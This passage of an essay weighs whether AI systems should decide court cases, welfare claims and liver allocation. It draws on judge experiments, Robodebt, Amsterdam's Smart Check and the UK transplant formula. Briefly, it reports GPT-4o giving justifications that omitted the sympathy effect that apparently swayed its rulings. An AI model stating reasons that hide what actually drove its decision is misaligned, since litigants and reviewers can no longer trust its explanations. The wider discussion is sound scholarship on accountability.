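The damages cap is the best evidence for this. Only 31% of the judges applied Kansas law, although 46% should have done so on Klerman and Spamann's reading. The shortfall was 17 percentage points under South Dakota's loose standard and 8 under Wyoming's rule, which fits the idea that judges disliked the cap and used their discretion to avoid it. With so few judges, these differences could be due to chance. The dislike would be understandable, since the cap leaves a disfigured woman with a third of what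 the court thought she had lost. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. Kansas's supreme court struck down its cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment.

Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like a law student, and nobody wants students as judges. This argument is weak because the war-crimes appeal didn't require running a trial or assessing a witness, which students have never done. The definition of a crime can't depend on whether the defendant later joined a reconciliation commission, so the students seem to have done better at the task they were given. It is also hard to explain as wisdom that the judges were more likely to uphold the sympathetic defendant's conviction when the precedent was against it than when the precedent supported it.

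Departing from the law is easier to defend when the judge does it openly. Two Wyoming judges refused to apply the cap by invoking a public policy exception, which the driver could have challenged on appeal. In South Dakota, 17 judges chose Nebraska law when the friends' home state was Kansas, and none of them mentioned the cap. If the cap was their real reason, the driver would face a bill three times as large without learning why. GPT-4o made the same choice in 21 runs and mentioned the cap in 7 of them.

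Newer tests suggest that formalism depends partly on the instructions. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals across about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. People weighed the two against each other, but a court using these models would have to choose which one the models followed at the expense of the other.

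Language models also show some human-like biases. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports that five models had a stronger tendency than people to judge someone's character favorably because that person was a victim. Prestigious credentials influenced the models less than they influenced people.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) finds that every model tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. This shows that the models were consistent and close to normal practice, but not that their sentences were just.

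### Deciding for a reason

Suppose an AI does apply the law better than judges, and exercises whatever discretion it allows better too. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that the AI's rulings would still be deficient as legal decisions, even if they matched a good judge's word for word.

The argument uses two invented creatures. A Martian knows the position of every particle and can calculate what marks a judge would leave on the page. A "syntax monster" knows the statistical patterns in existing texts and can calculate what words the judge would write. People appoint these creatures as judges, and one orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the Martian can only tell him about particles, and the monster only about patterns of letters. Neither answer is even an attempt to justify taking Tom's money. A human judge might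 give a bad reason, but it would at least be a justification, and Tom could dispute it.

The monster could still replace an economist who forecasts the market, because a forecast, unlike a court's order, needs no moral justification. Ebrahimi Afrouzi holds that any AI that works by finding correlations is in the monster's position, however advanced it becomes.

One difficulty is that GPT-5 does produce the right kind of answer to questions like Tom's. In one run, it generated these reasons: both friends lived in Nebraska, their relationship was centred there, and a precedent the driver relied on was different. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply that this explanation is only more text, and that the decision doesn't rest on it. We do care what a decision rests on. If a judge ruled against Tom because she disliked his accent and then wrote a flawless opinion, she would have wronged him even if he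 owed the money.

The experiments offer some evidence on this. The older GPT-4.1 always chose the law of the friends' home state, so it got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong. That looks like how the monster works. GPT-5's answer changed when the legally relevant facts changed, but stayed the same when the paramedic became a drug dealer. GPT-5 also wasn't predicting what these judges would write, since it disagreed with nearly half of them.

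A system that responds to the right facts may still not be deciding for a reason. A thermostat responds to the temperature, but it doesn't heat the room for a reason. But a complete description of a judge's neurons would not include her reasons, and we don't conclude that she has none. Ebrahimi Afrouzi stipulates that the Martian and the monster can only predict. That is fair in a thought experiment, but a critic of real AI judges has to show that they too can only predict, and pointing out that they learned from correlations is not enough to show this.

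### Whether a machine's ruling is law

In *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) asks whether law made by AI could have the legitimacy of law made by people. The term "hard problem" comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who distinguished the hard problem of consciousness from easier questions about how the brain works. For Avery, bias and opacity are easy problems in the sense that we can imagine what a solution would look like, but the hard problem would remain even if an AI reproduced human legal reasoning perfectly.

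If a robot safely removes an appendix, nobody doubts that it has performed a real appendectomy. A legal ruling may be different, because its authority may depend on people having argued about it, interpreted it and accepted responsibility for it. Avery treats this as an open question.

Some uses of AI in court seem harmless whatever makes one legal decision better than another. Colin Birss, an English appeal judge, asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the paragraph it wrote in his judgment. He already knew what the summary should say, so he could adopt it as his own, much as judges adopt drafts by their clerks. It would be harder to call the paragraph his if he had been unable to check it.

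Avery explains legitimacy in terms of people seeing the law as fair, and therefore trusting and obeying it. AI courts would be legitimate in this sense if people came to trust them as much as human ones. The objection that AI courts lack legitimacy would then also rest on results, since the worry would be that people might stop obeying the law. A non-consequentialist objection has to explain why people would be wrong to accept an AI's rulings even if they were happy to.

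Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American legal scholars, argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be subject to judgment themselves. A judge who decides what a careless driver owes may injure someone while driving home and have to appear before another judge. She and the driver are therefore equals under the law, even though she is deciding his case. GPT-5 can't injure a passenger or lose its savings, so it would always be above the people it judged.

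The objection passes the equal-results test because it concerns the relationship between the judge and the person judged, not the quality of the ruling. But human judges meet the condition only loosely. A judge with a secure salary will probably never claim welfare benefits, and a citizen who rules on deportations can't be deported. Several small countries appoint foreign judges to their highest courts, and these judges may go home without ever living under their own rulings. It would be strange to say they wrong the litigants. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that a foreign judge is still subject to some court somewhere and knows what it's like to be at another person's mercy. But this answer seems to depend more on the judge being human than on her legal position.

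### Standing behind a decision

A judge is answerable for her decisions and can't disclaim responsibility by saying that a ruling simply came out that way. The parties can expect reasons from her, a higher court can examine those reasons, and people can blame her if she acted unjustly.

An AI can give reasons for its decisions, and Posner and Saran found GPT-5's opinions clear and accurate in every case they reviewed. But Posner warned in an April 2026 lecture that the reasons an AI gives may not be what produced its decision, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* His experiments with Saran support the warning. When they told GPT-4o to decide the war-crimes appeal as a legal realist, it still upheld the conviction but now justified the result by the realities of modern warfare. When they asked it to assess the trial court's ruling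 as a scholar, its answers varied with how sympathetic the commander was, though it never mentioned sympathy in its reasons.

The judges never mentioned sympathy in their reasons either, although it seems to have affected their decisions. The parity reply therefore works here, as Cox argued it does for conscientious judges who are unsure of the law. An AI may even be easier to check. A party who suspects prejudice could ask the court to run the case again with the paramedic and the drug dealer swapped, which can't be done with a judge who has already made up her mind.

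Someone also has to stand behind the reasons for a decision. *What is it like to be a Judge* argues that an AI can't do this because its developer may retrain or replace it before the appeal is heard, whereas a judge remains the same person over time. But judges die and retire, and their rulings still stand. In the car accident case, each participant took over from a fictional Judge Simmons, who had fallen ill after making findings of fact, and his findings still counted because the court stood behind them.

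A court could also keep an old model and consult it during the appeal, but the model may not give the same decision again. When Posner and Saran repeated the war-crimes experiment with settings meant to reproduce the same outputs, GPT-4o gave a different decision in 24 of 100 runs.

The chance to blame the judge is harder to replace. If a judge ignores the evidence, the losing party can reasonably resent her, and she can feel ashamed or apologise. If an AI does, the party can blame the officials who chose it, but they never considered the case. This gives people some reason to want a human judge, though someone claiming $750,000 for pain and disfigurement might prefer a more reliable ruling to having a person to blame.

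Juries are a problem for anyone who thinks answerability is essential. In an English or American criminal trial, twelve people can convict a defendant of murder without giving any reasons, so the defendant never finds out which witness they believed. The judge instructs them on the law, and an appeal court can correct some errors, but a court could apply the same safeguards to an AI.

Juries are easier to defend on Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's view. Jurors are ordinary members of the public who could be on trial themselves next year, and this may be why people accept an unexplained verdict from them that they would not accept from an official. If so, being judged by one's equals can make up for a lack of reasons. It is less clear that good reasons are enough when the judge is not an equal. The example of foreign judges suggests that they are, but foreign judges are still people whom the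 parties can blame. An AI that gave no reasons would have neither advantage, so the case for letting it replace a jury would have to rest entirely on results.

### Close cases

Posner's preference for human judges is strongest when the arguments on each side are evenly balanced. In such a case, he said in the lecture, he would want "a human to flip the coin" so that people could argue about the result. If the law really supports both answers equally, letting an AI decide can't prevent any errors, so even a slight reason to prefer a person is enough.

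But people can be wronged in close cases without anyone making an error. When the accident was in Nebraska and the friends lived in Kansas, 6 of the 23 South Dakota judges capped the damages. If the standard allowed both answers, each judge acted lawfully, yet $500,000 depended on which judge heard the case. GPT-5 would have treated every such plaintiff alike.

It would have done so by settling an open question the same way everywhere. When judges disagree, a higher court or a legislature can see that the law is unclear and decide what it should be. A single model used in every courtroom would hide the disagreement, and its developer's choices could become law without anyone voting for them. Judges could reduce this risk by reviewing the AI's rulings and deciding unclear cases themselves. Posner and Saran similarly suggest that AI resolve low-stakes disputes that call for applying rules mechanically.

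Private arbitration may adopt AI before the courts do. The American Arbitration Association, which administers private arbitrations, has developed an AI platform meant to make decisions faster and much more cheaply. Its head, Bridget McCormack, was previously chief justice of Michigan. According to Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, she used to review complaints that lower-court judges had overlooked key evidence or failed to rule on some of the issues. An AI that dealt with every argument would meet that complaint, and parties who had freely agreed to use it would have weaker grounds for objecting to a machine. If a human arbitrator also has to approve the award, the parties have someone to hold responsible, but that person can answer for the decision only if they have read the case file.

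## Welfare benefits: the claim to be judged as an individual and given reasons

The plaintiff in a car accident case gets a hearing and a written judgment, but someone whose benefits stop may get only a letter, and perhaps no official has read the file. Governments have automated welfare decisions for years, mostly with tools far simpler than GPT-5. Robodebt in Australia and Smart Check in Amsterdam are two of the best-documented examples.

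### Robodebt

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. In 2015 the government began using software to find recipients who had declared too little income. The software compared their declarations with what employers had reported to the tax office, often as one figure for the whole year. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as the recipient's income.

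Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in all. She then starts a degree, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights of the tax year and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the benefit fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She truthfully declares no income and owes nothing. But averaging gives her an income of

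A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000

in every fortnight, including those when she was studying. With that income, her benefit would have been 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50. The software concludes that she received A$450 too much 13 times over, which makes a debt of A$5,850. Robodebt also added a 10% penalty.

These errors were systematic because people tend to claim benefits when they are earning less than usual, and at those times their yearly average is higher than their real income. The method worked only for people with steady pay. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students are especially unlikely to have steady pay, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

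A Royal Commission, a form of public inquiry, investigated the scheme. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), staff had previously treated a discrepancy only as a reason to look into someone's file. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year and asked employers for details where necessary. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. Recipients had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. By late January 2017, 76% of people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

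The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt produced bad results, so someone who wants AI to decide because of its results can condemn the scheme and ask for better software. But the Commission also describes people who did owe money and could not find out how much or why, and correct arithmetic would not have resolved their complaint.

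### Smart Check

In Amsterdam, caseworkers screen each application for benefits and pass doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city designed Smart Check to take over this screening so that the city could investigate fewer people and find more errors.

According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and the number of addresses they had on file. Its developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations, left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model that shows how it arrives at each score. After the screening, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check the model's choice,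 another would investigate and a third would decide.

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations equally, so it measured what share of each group the model wrongly flagged. An audit, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, gives the results of the first test:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
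| Share of flagged applicants who did not need investigating | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was biased against foreigners by the city's measure. However, flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistaken, so by that measure the model was biased against Dutch citizens. The city largely closed the gap on its own measure by adjusting the training data, but this widened the other gap and made the model less fair to full-time parents.

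In 2023 the city tried the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It also led to more investigations, though the people it flagged were hardly more likely to need investigating than those caseworkers had picked. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the cut-off score too low, which would have been easy to fix, but that doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. The city's own research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports more favourably that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

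Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. Screening went back to the caseworkers, who, by the city's own analysis, had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the reporters that this was "a bit like no decision".

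In March 2022, before the first test, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had told the city to drop the project. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The objection about proportionality depends partly on results, since a more accurate model would affect fewer honest people, but the objection about rights may not. The council was not defending the caseworkers. When reporters asked council member Anke van der Vliet whether the existing system discriminated, she said it did and that the council had always said so.

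### Being judged as an individual

To apply the equal-results test, suppose an agency's AI makes fewer wrong decisions than its officials do, for every group of claimants. The Australian student takes café shifts in March and mistakenly declares too little income. The AI correctly works out that she owes A$600. She can't object that the figure is wrong, but she might object that nobody treated her as an individual or told her why she had to pay.

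The objection about individual treatment applies much more to some automated decisions than to others. When the AI works out the student's debt from her own payslips, it uses facts about her. A fraud model, by contrast, might flag a man with several addresses on file because other people with several addresses turned out to have problems with their applications. He can complain that he is being judged on other people's cases.

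In *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*, Orwat (2024) connects this complaint with German constitutional law, under which the state may not treat a human being as a mere object. Algorithms often sort people into categories built from data about others. Orwat argues that if a decision considers only these categories, it reduces a person to a few characteristics and he cannot express his individuality. Greater accuracy might not help, because even an accurate profile can impose on someone a description he had no part in making.

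Orwat takes a more exact test from the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson. To treat someone as an individual, a decision-maker must give proper weight to the available evidence of how that person has shaped their own life, and must not judge their choices in a way that belittles their ability to make them. Scoring a man on his earlier benefit claims would fail this test if the score left out a letter explaining that he had left work to nurse his mother.

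The parity reply is strong here because officials generalise too. A caseworker who becomes suspicious of an applicant with three addresses is also relying on other people's cases. Even a payslip is evidence of someone's earnings only because most payslips are genuine. A right never to be judged by generalisations would therefore rule out human decisions as well. Until 2007, Amsterdam came close to respecting such a right by sending officials to the home of every applicant. Many applicants would probably have preferred a score to a home visit, even though the visits singled nobody out.

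Individual attention can also be worse than none. In 1984 a Dutch mother named Albine Grumböck learned that a neighbour who worked for the local social services office had been secretly watching her home and recording a male friend's visits. The office cut off her benefits because he might have been supporting her, and she had to go to court to overturn the decision. The office had treated her as an individual rather than as a statistic. Orwat recognises the danger and holds that people should control any personal data an agency uses to get to know them better.

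### The right to be an exception

A more modest version of the claim avoids some of these problems. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, note that a rule learned from data will fail for some people, and that usually nobody can tell in advance which people. They argue that a decision-maker therefore should not presume that the rule suits the person at hand. Before seriously harming her, the decision-maker must take care to rule out that she is an exception, and must take more care when the possible harm is greater.

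The decision-maker first has to establish how much harm a decision could do, and then ask how individualised the rule is, meaning how much relevant information about the person it takes into account. Robodebt did badly here because it ignored when people had earned their money, even though their entitlement depended on it. But more detail doesn't always help, because a model that bases its prediction on similar people in the past will find fewer of them the more closely it describes the person.

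The decision-maker must also consider how much uncertainty remains. Better information can reduce only some of it, because much of what will happen to a person is not yet settled. Cen and Raghavan imagine an official deciding whether to confine a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will commit murder. Even if the prediction used everything there is to know on the day of birth, it would not justify the confinement.

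An agency that tossed a coin to decide who had committed fraud would violate this right even when the coin picked out a real fraudster, because the right concerns how good the grounds for a decision are. But a well-tested AI could have better grounds than a tired official. Cen and Raghavan accept that an algorithm may make the final decision if it takes proper account of uncertainty.

They also accept that people rely on averages. One of their answers to the parity reply is that software repeats its mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 people are entitled to help from each of three agencies, and that each agency wrongly refuses 10% of them. That makes 300 wrong refusals. If the agencies employ officials whose mistakes are unrelated, about

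1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

person will get three refusals. If all three use the same software, the same 100 people will get three refusals each. The error rate is identical, but those 100 people get no help at all.

Each of them has a much larger complaint than someone whom one agency refuses and two accept. So the objection holds even if AI and officials make the same number of errors. But it doesn't show that people should decide, because the agencies could use different models or check repeated refusals in another way. Officials' mistakes can also be related, as the pattern among Amsterdam's caseworkers shows.

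Cen and Raghavan also think people are better at taking in unexpected facts, because most models can use only the inputs they were built for. Smart Check, for example, could use only its 15 characteristics. This limit applies much less to language models, which can read a letter about a sick mother and ask for more details.

### Why the powerful owe explanations

Orwat also discusses a less demanding view of dignity from the legal scholars Martini and Nink. They think an automated decision treats someone as a mere object only if it harms her without giving her a proper way to defend herself. An agency could avoid this by telling her about the decision, explaining the main reasons if she asks, and letting her respond so that it can reconsider if necessary. Orwat objects that this procedure can leave too much to the claimant, who has to find out about the decision and then argue for a human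 review. Robodebt supports the objection. Only about 40% of recipients made contact in early trials, and the department used averaging on people who did not respond.

People need to know the reasons for a decision to defend themselves against it. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that governments and companies that govern people owe explanations even when nobody has a mistake to correct. Power over others threatens their freedom, their equality and their ability to govern themselves together. Good results show only that the power serves a good purpose. It must also follow proper procedures, and the people using it must have the right to do so. Lazar holds that neither condition is fully met unless the public can check that it is, so the powerful must be able to explain their decisions.

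In Lazar's example, a town appoints 100 litter constables by a secret lottery and keeps no record of the result. One of them orders a resident to pick up some litter. She can't prove that she is a constable, so Lazar doubts that her order gives the resident any reason to obey, even though the town did choose her.

Lazar goes further and claims that people who can't tell whether they are being treated as equals are not being treated as equals. This seems too strong. If a flood destroyed the files of a fair benefits office, nobody could check its past decisions, but they would still have been fair. The claimants would lack assurance that they had been treated fairly, and people who depend on the office for next month's rent have good reason to want it.

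Some people think accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients, for example, would take a drug that works better for unknown reasons over a worse one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine is a special case because trials can show whether a drug works, patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors want much the same thing as their patients. A benefits agency, by contrast, may be trying to save money at the claimant's expense. The Australian government expected the package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

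This reply is weaker under the equal-results test, which assumes that the system is accurate. Lazar also argues that people have reason to overthrow a dictator even if he is wise and kind. That argument still holds under the test, but it more clearly supports a duty to explain how the whole system works than a duty to explain one student's debt. Lazar largely accepts this, holding that explanations are owed mainly to the political community and that a person who receives a justified decision will often have no valid complaint about how it was made. If so, the student's objection is more the public's to make than hers.

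The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right that would belong to the student herself. In *The Right to Explanation*, which Lazar regards as complementary, Vredenburgh bases this right on informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to look after her own interests when dealing with institutions that have power over her. The student needs to know the rules in advance so she can work out how many shifts she can take before her benefit falls. Afterwards, she needs to know how the agency applied the rules so she can challenge a mistake.

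Challenging mistakes matters less if the agency makes very few. But even with a perfect system, the student would still need to know the rule to plan her shifts. She might also think the rule itself is unjust, and she can't argue against it if nobody tells her what it is. Vredenburgh's right therefore survives the equal-results test, though in a weaker form.

Officials, like judges, often can't say what really moved them. Lazar answers that an adequate explanation covers which rule applied, what evidence the decision-maker used, whether similar cases came out the same way and who had authority to decide. It doesn't depend on private motives. An agency can give such an explanation of its software's decisions without fully understanding how the model works.

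The failure to explain Robodebt had little to do with technology, since its averaging was simple division by 26. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. More transparent software would not have stopped the two officials whom the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found to have engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that one had misled another department during the preparation of the Cabinet submission, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme.

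### Whether either claim requires a human

Smart Check's scores could be explained better than most caseworkers' decisions. The model showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's score, while a caseworker's hunch comes with no such breakdown. But suppose a man learns that his addresses and earlier claims took him past the cut-off. He now knows exactly why the model flagged him, but even a complete explanation doesn't meet his claim to be judged as an individual if it shows that the decision rested on his resemblance to other people.

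An AI could do better than this. It might tell the student that in each of two fortnights in March she earned A$900 but declared A$300, so her benefit should have been A$100 instead of A$400. It could attach the payslips, state the rule and invite her to reply. If she answered that one payment was for work she had done in January, it could check with her employer and correct the debt. It would then have used facts about her and responded to her argument, which seems to meet both claims even though no human has read her reply.

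Posner's warning about the reasons an AI gives matters less for a calculation like this one, because the student can check whether the payslips and the rule support the debt. It matters more when an agency judges whether someone has a "reasonable excuse" for missing an appointment, because a plausible explanation could hide a prejudice.

Someone might also argue, much as Susienka does, that only a person can truly consider another person's case. That standard requires more than a decision based on the right facts and reasons, so it needs a separate defence as a claim about dignity.

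Lazar's argument does require some human involvement, because an explanation must show which people shaped the system and who authorised them, so that the public can hold them to account. Officials who had approved the AI's rules and tested its decisions could meet this requirement without reading the student's file.

### Bending the rules

Suppose a claimant loses a month's benefit because he missed a deadline while he was in hospital, and the rules make no exception for illness. A sympathetic official might accept his late form anyway. One reason Orwat gives for keeping officials involved is that they can consider circumstances that a program leaves out. They can also weigh competing interests when a rule is vague.

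The case for discretion is strongest when a rigid rule would do terrible harm. Cen and Raghavan recall that some American states once made the death penalty automatic for certain crimes. Some juries refused to convict murderers because they did not want the defendant executed. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a court must consider the offender's character and the circumstances of the crime before imposing a death sentence.

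As in sentencing, discretion leads to unequal treatment. A second man who misses the same deadline because of the same illness may meet a stricter official and lose a month's benefits. Officials may also be more willing to help people who explain themselves well or remind them of their own families. A fixed rule would treat both men badly but alike, and neither would have to win anyone's sympathy.

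An agency could reduce this unfairness by allowing officials to bend rules only in a claimant's favour, and by recording each exception so that the next person in the same position could ask for it. Employing people does not guarantee leniency. A spokesperson for Amsterdam said that the national welfare system "obliges municipalities to punish", so a kind caseworker there may have little room to help.

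An agency could also give an AI the power to make exceptions. If it excused one man's late form because he was in hospital, it could do the same for everyone else in his position that day. No group of officials could do this as reliably. That would remove much of the inequality, but, as with a single model in every courtroom, the AI's choices could become law without a vote. The legislature may have considered an exception for illness and rejected it. The agency could require the AI to refer new kinds of exception to officials or ministers, who would decide once for everybody. The man might then have to wait for their decision, whereas a caseworker could have accepted his form immediately.

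## Triage and refusal of treatment: dignity and who bears the decision

An agency can repay a benefit it wrongly withheld, but a patient wrongly denied a transplant may die before anyone notices the mistake. Triage, the ranking of patients when there is too little treatment for all of them, also leaves people without what they need even when the decision is perfect, unlike most benefit claims. If one liver becomes available and hundreds of people need it, nearly all of them will go without.

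### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

Since March 2018, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score has ranked most adults waiting for a liver in the UK. It uses conventional statistics and is far simpler than a language model, but it already does much of what critics of AI deciders worry about. Doctors decide who is eligible for a transplant (NHS Blood and Transplant, *FAQs for National Liver Offering Scheme*, 2018). For many livers, the formula then determines which of these patients gets the first offer.

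NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the procedure for adult donors who are brain-dead. Patients with special priority come first, including those likely to die within days. If none of them takes the liver, a computer does the following:

1. It chooses between two lists at random. The main list, for people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, has a 90% chance. The other, for people with less common conditions, has a 10% chance and goes by waiting time.
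2. If it has chosen the main list, it leaves out anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kilograms.
3. For each remaining patient, it predicts survival without a transplant and survival with this particular liver. It uses 16 facts about the patient, such as age and blood sodium, and six about the donor.
4. It subtracts the first prediction from the second. Within the rules on blood groups, the patient with the largest difference gets the first offer.

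The transplant centre has 45 minutes to respond. A surgeon who thinks the liver is too risky for the patient can decline it, and the offer passes to the next patient.

Livers from donors who die when their heart stops go to a transplant centre, where doctors usually choose which of their own patients receives them. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, these livers accounted for 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants between March 2018 and September 2025. The UK therefore allocates livers both by formula and by human choice.

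### Fewer deaths, but longer waits for the young

Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, while survival after a transplant got no worse. The later figures are less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The scheme also replaced regional sharing with a national list, which may explain part of the early gain.

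The formula's main fault comes from a technical choice to count only the first five years of survival, because the people who built it didn't have ready access to longer records. The effect shows up in its predictions for patients like those Edinburgh's transplant unit assessed between 2002 and 2023. The two age groups below were equally ill by the standard measures.

| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
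|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

With a transplant, nearly everyone gets more than four of the five years, so the score depends mainly on how soon a patient would die without one. Younger patients survive longer without a transplant, so they score lower. But suppose the typical younger patient would live another 30 years with a new liver and the typical older patient another 12. Over a lifetime, the younger patient would gain about 28 years and the older one about 11, so the younger patient would rank higher.

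Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a patient group had pointed this out in 2015. They also describe Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who discovered by accident that a formula would decide her place in the queue. No doctor could override it, and she had no way to appeal. BBC News reported in *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than people over 60.

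This may not be unfair. Someone with nine months to live arguably has a stronger claim than someone with more than two years, and a hospital that always helped the most urgent patient first would also favour the old. But the scheme's designers said they were ranking people by benefit, and the formula does badly by that standard. Whether it does better than doctors depends on whether you count deaths on the waiting list or years of life gained.

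Another fault, harder to defend, was that the formula predicted a patient with liver cancer would survive longer than an otherwise identical patient without it. As a result, for three years it rarely directed livers to people with cancer. A 2022 revision was meant to correct this.

The formula also leaves out how patients feel. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, one person recalls waiting more than three years, too ill to do anything but nap on the sofa. Another had secretly planned suicide. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, an official review later recommended measuring quality of life, no longer using age as an unadjusted variable, and creating an appeals process. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reported that the review was complete and that work to implement it would follow.

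These complaints are all about results. To apply the equal-results test, suppose a corrected formula ranks patients at least as well as doctors would, judged by whatever mix of urgency and benefit is right. A patient ranked second might still object that no person made that decision.

### California's rule on refusing treatment

California has already given some patients a right of this kind. Under its Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, a health insurer may refuse to pay for treatment as medically unnecessary only if a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, makes that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers may still use AI to handle requests, and the law does not bar software from approving them.

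This lopsided arrangement has the unusual advantage that leaving the final decision to a human never causes a patient to go without treatment. Suppose an insurer pays for everything its software approves and sends only the remaining requests to clinicians. The clinicians can then overturn the software's refusals but not its approvals. This takes up clinicians' time and causes some delay, and the insurer spends money on treatments that the software would have been right to refuse. Other policyholders will end up paying for most of this.

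Livers can't be handled in this way, since approving one patient means passing over another.

One can defend the California law simply as a protection against mistakes. But many people would want a human to make such a refusal even if the software were more accurate, and Susienka tries to explain why.

### Bearing the weight of a decision

Susienka starts from existing relationships. A doctor owes care to her patients, and a judge owes justice to the people in her court. Both also owe these people recognition respect. The philosopher Stephen Darwall introduced this term in 1977 to distinguish respect for someone as a person from esteem for their merits, such as a surgeon's skill. We owe recognition respect even to a patient who has ignored all medical advice.

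Susienka thinks this respect requires a moral agent to "bear the moral weight" of a decision that will change someone's life. The doctor must endorse the decision as right for this patient, knowing what it will mean for her. Someone who only reports a program's conclusion hasn't done this. The doctor must also face the patient's vulnerability, and Susienka thinks there is something wrong with a person who is unmoved by it.

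In her view, AI can't take moral responsibility because it lacks self-consciousness and emotions and doesn't share our vulnerability. She grants that AI systems pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but argues that responsibility requires more. Even if a future AI could take it, she would ask whether people should hand over a duty they owe to one another.

Other philosophers have written about "responsibility gaps", in which an AI does harm and nobody can fairly take the blame. Susienka is concerned with a gap that exists even when the AI is right.

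Susienka thinks that people who hand over such decisions also diminish themselves. She draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who held that democracy needs citizens with a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. People who must apply a rule to someone in front of them keep asking whether the rule is a good one. A doctor who has to tell a 31-year-old why she isn't getting a liver, for example, has a strong reason to question the five-year limit. This objection is partly about results, since doctors who stop deciding may become worse at it. But Susienka also thinks that people who believe they have nothing to contribute fail to respect their own dignity.

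She thinks people may reasonably conclude that using AI is the best option overall despite these losses, as long as they recognise the losses and try to limit them. She would also let individuals choose an AI judge, for instance if human courts have a history of treating people like them unfairly.

One of her supporting arguments, that an AI judges a patient by statistics about other people, is weaker. The parity reply works here as it did for caseworkers, since a liver specialist who gives a patient a year to live also relies on what happened to earlier patients.

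### The argument about autonomous weapons

A similar argument appeared earlier in the debate about weapons that select and attack targets without a human command. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' expert on unlawful killings, told its Human Rights Council in 2013 that such weapons might be wrong even if they obeyed the laws of war. He thought that a person should have to reckon with the loss of each life before ending it, and that machines should not have that power because they lack morality and mortality. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser developed the point in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), on which Susienka draws. They imagine a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but shoots only legitimate targets. They argue that something is wrong with his conduct even though it looks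 faultless, and that a machine's decisions would be similarly deficient because it can't act for the right reasons either.

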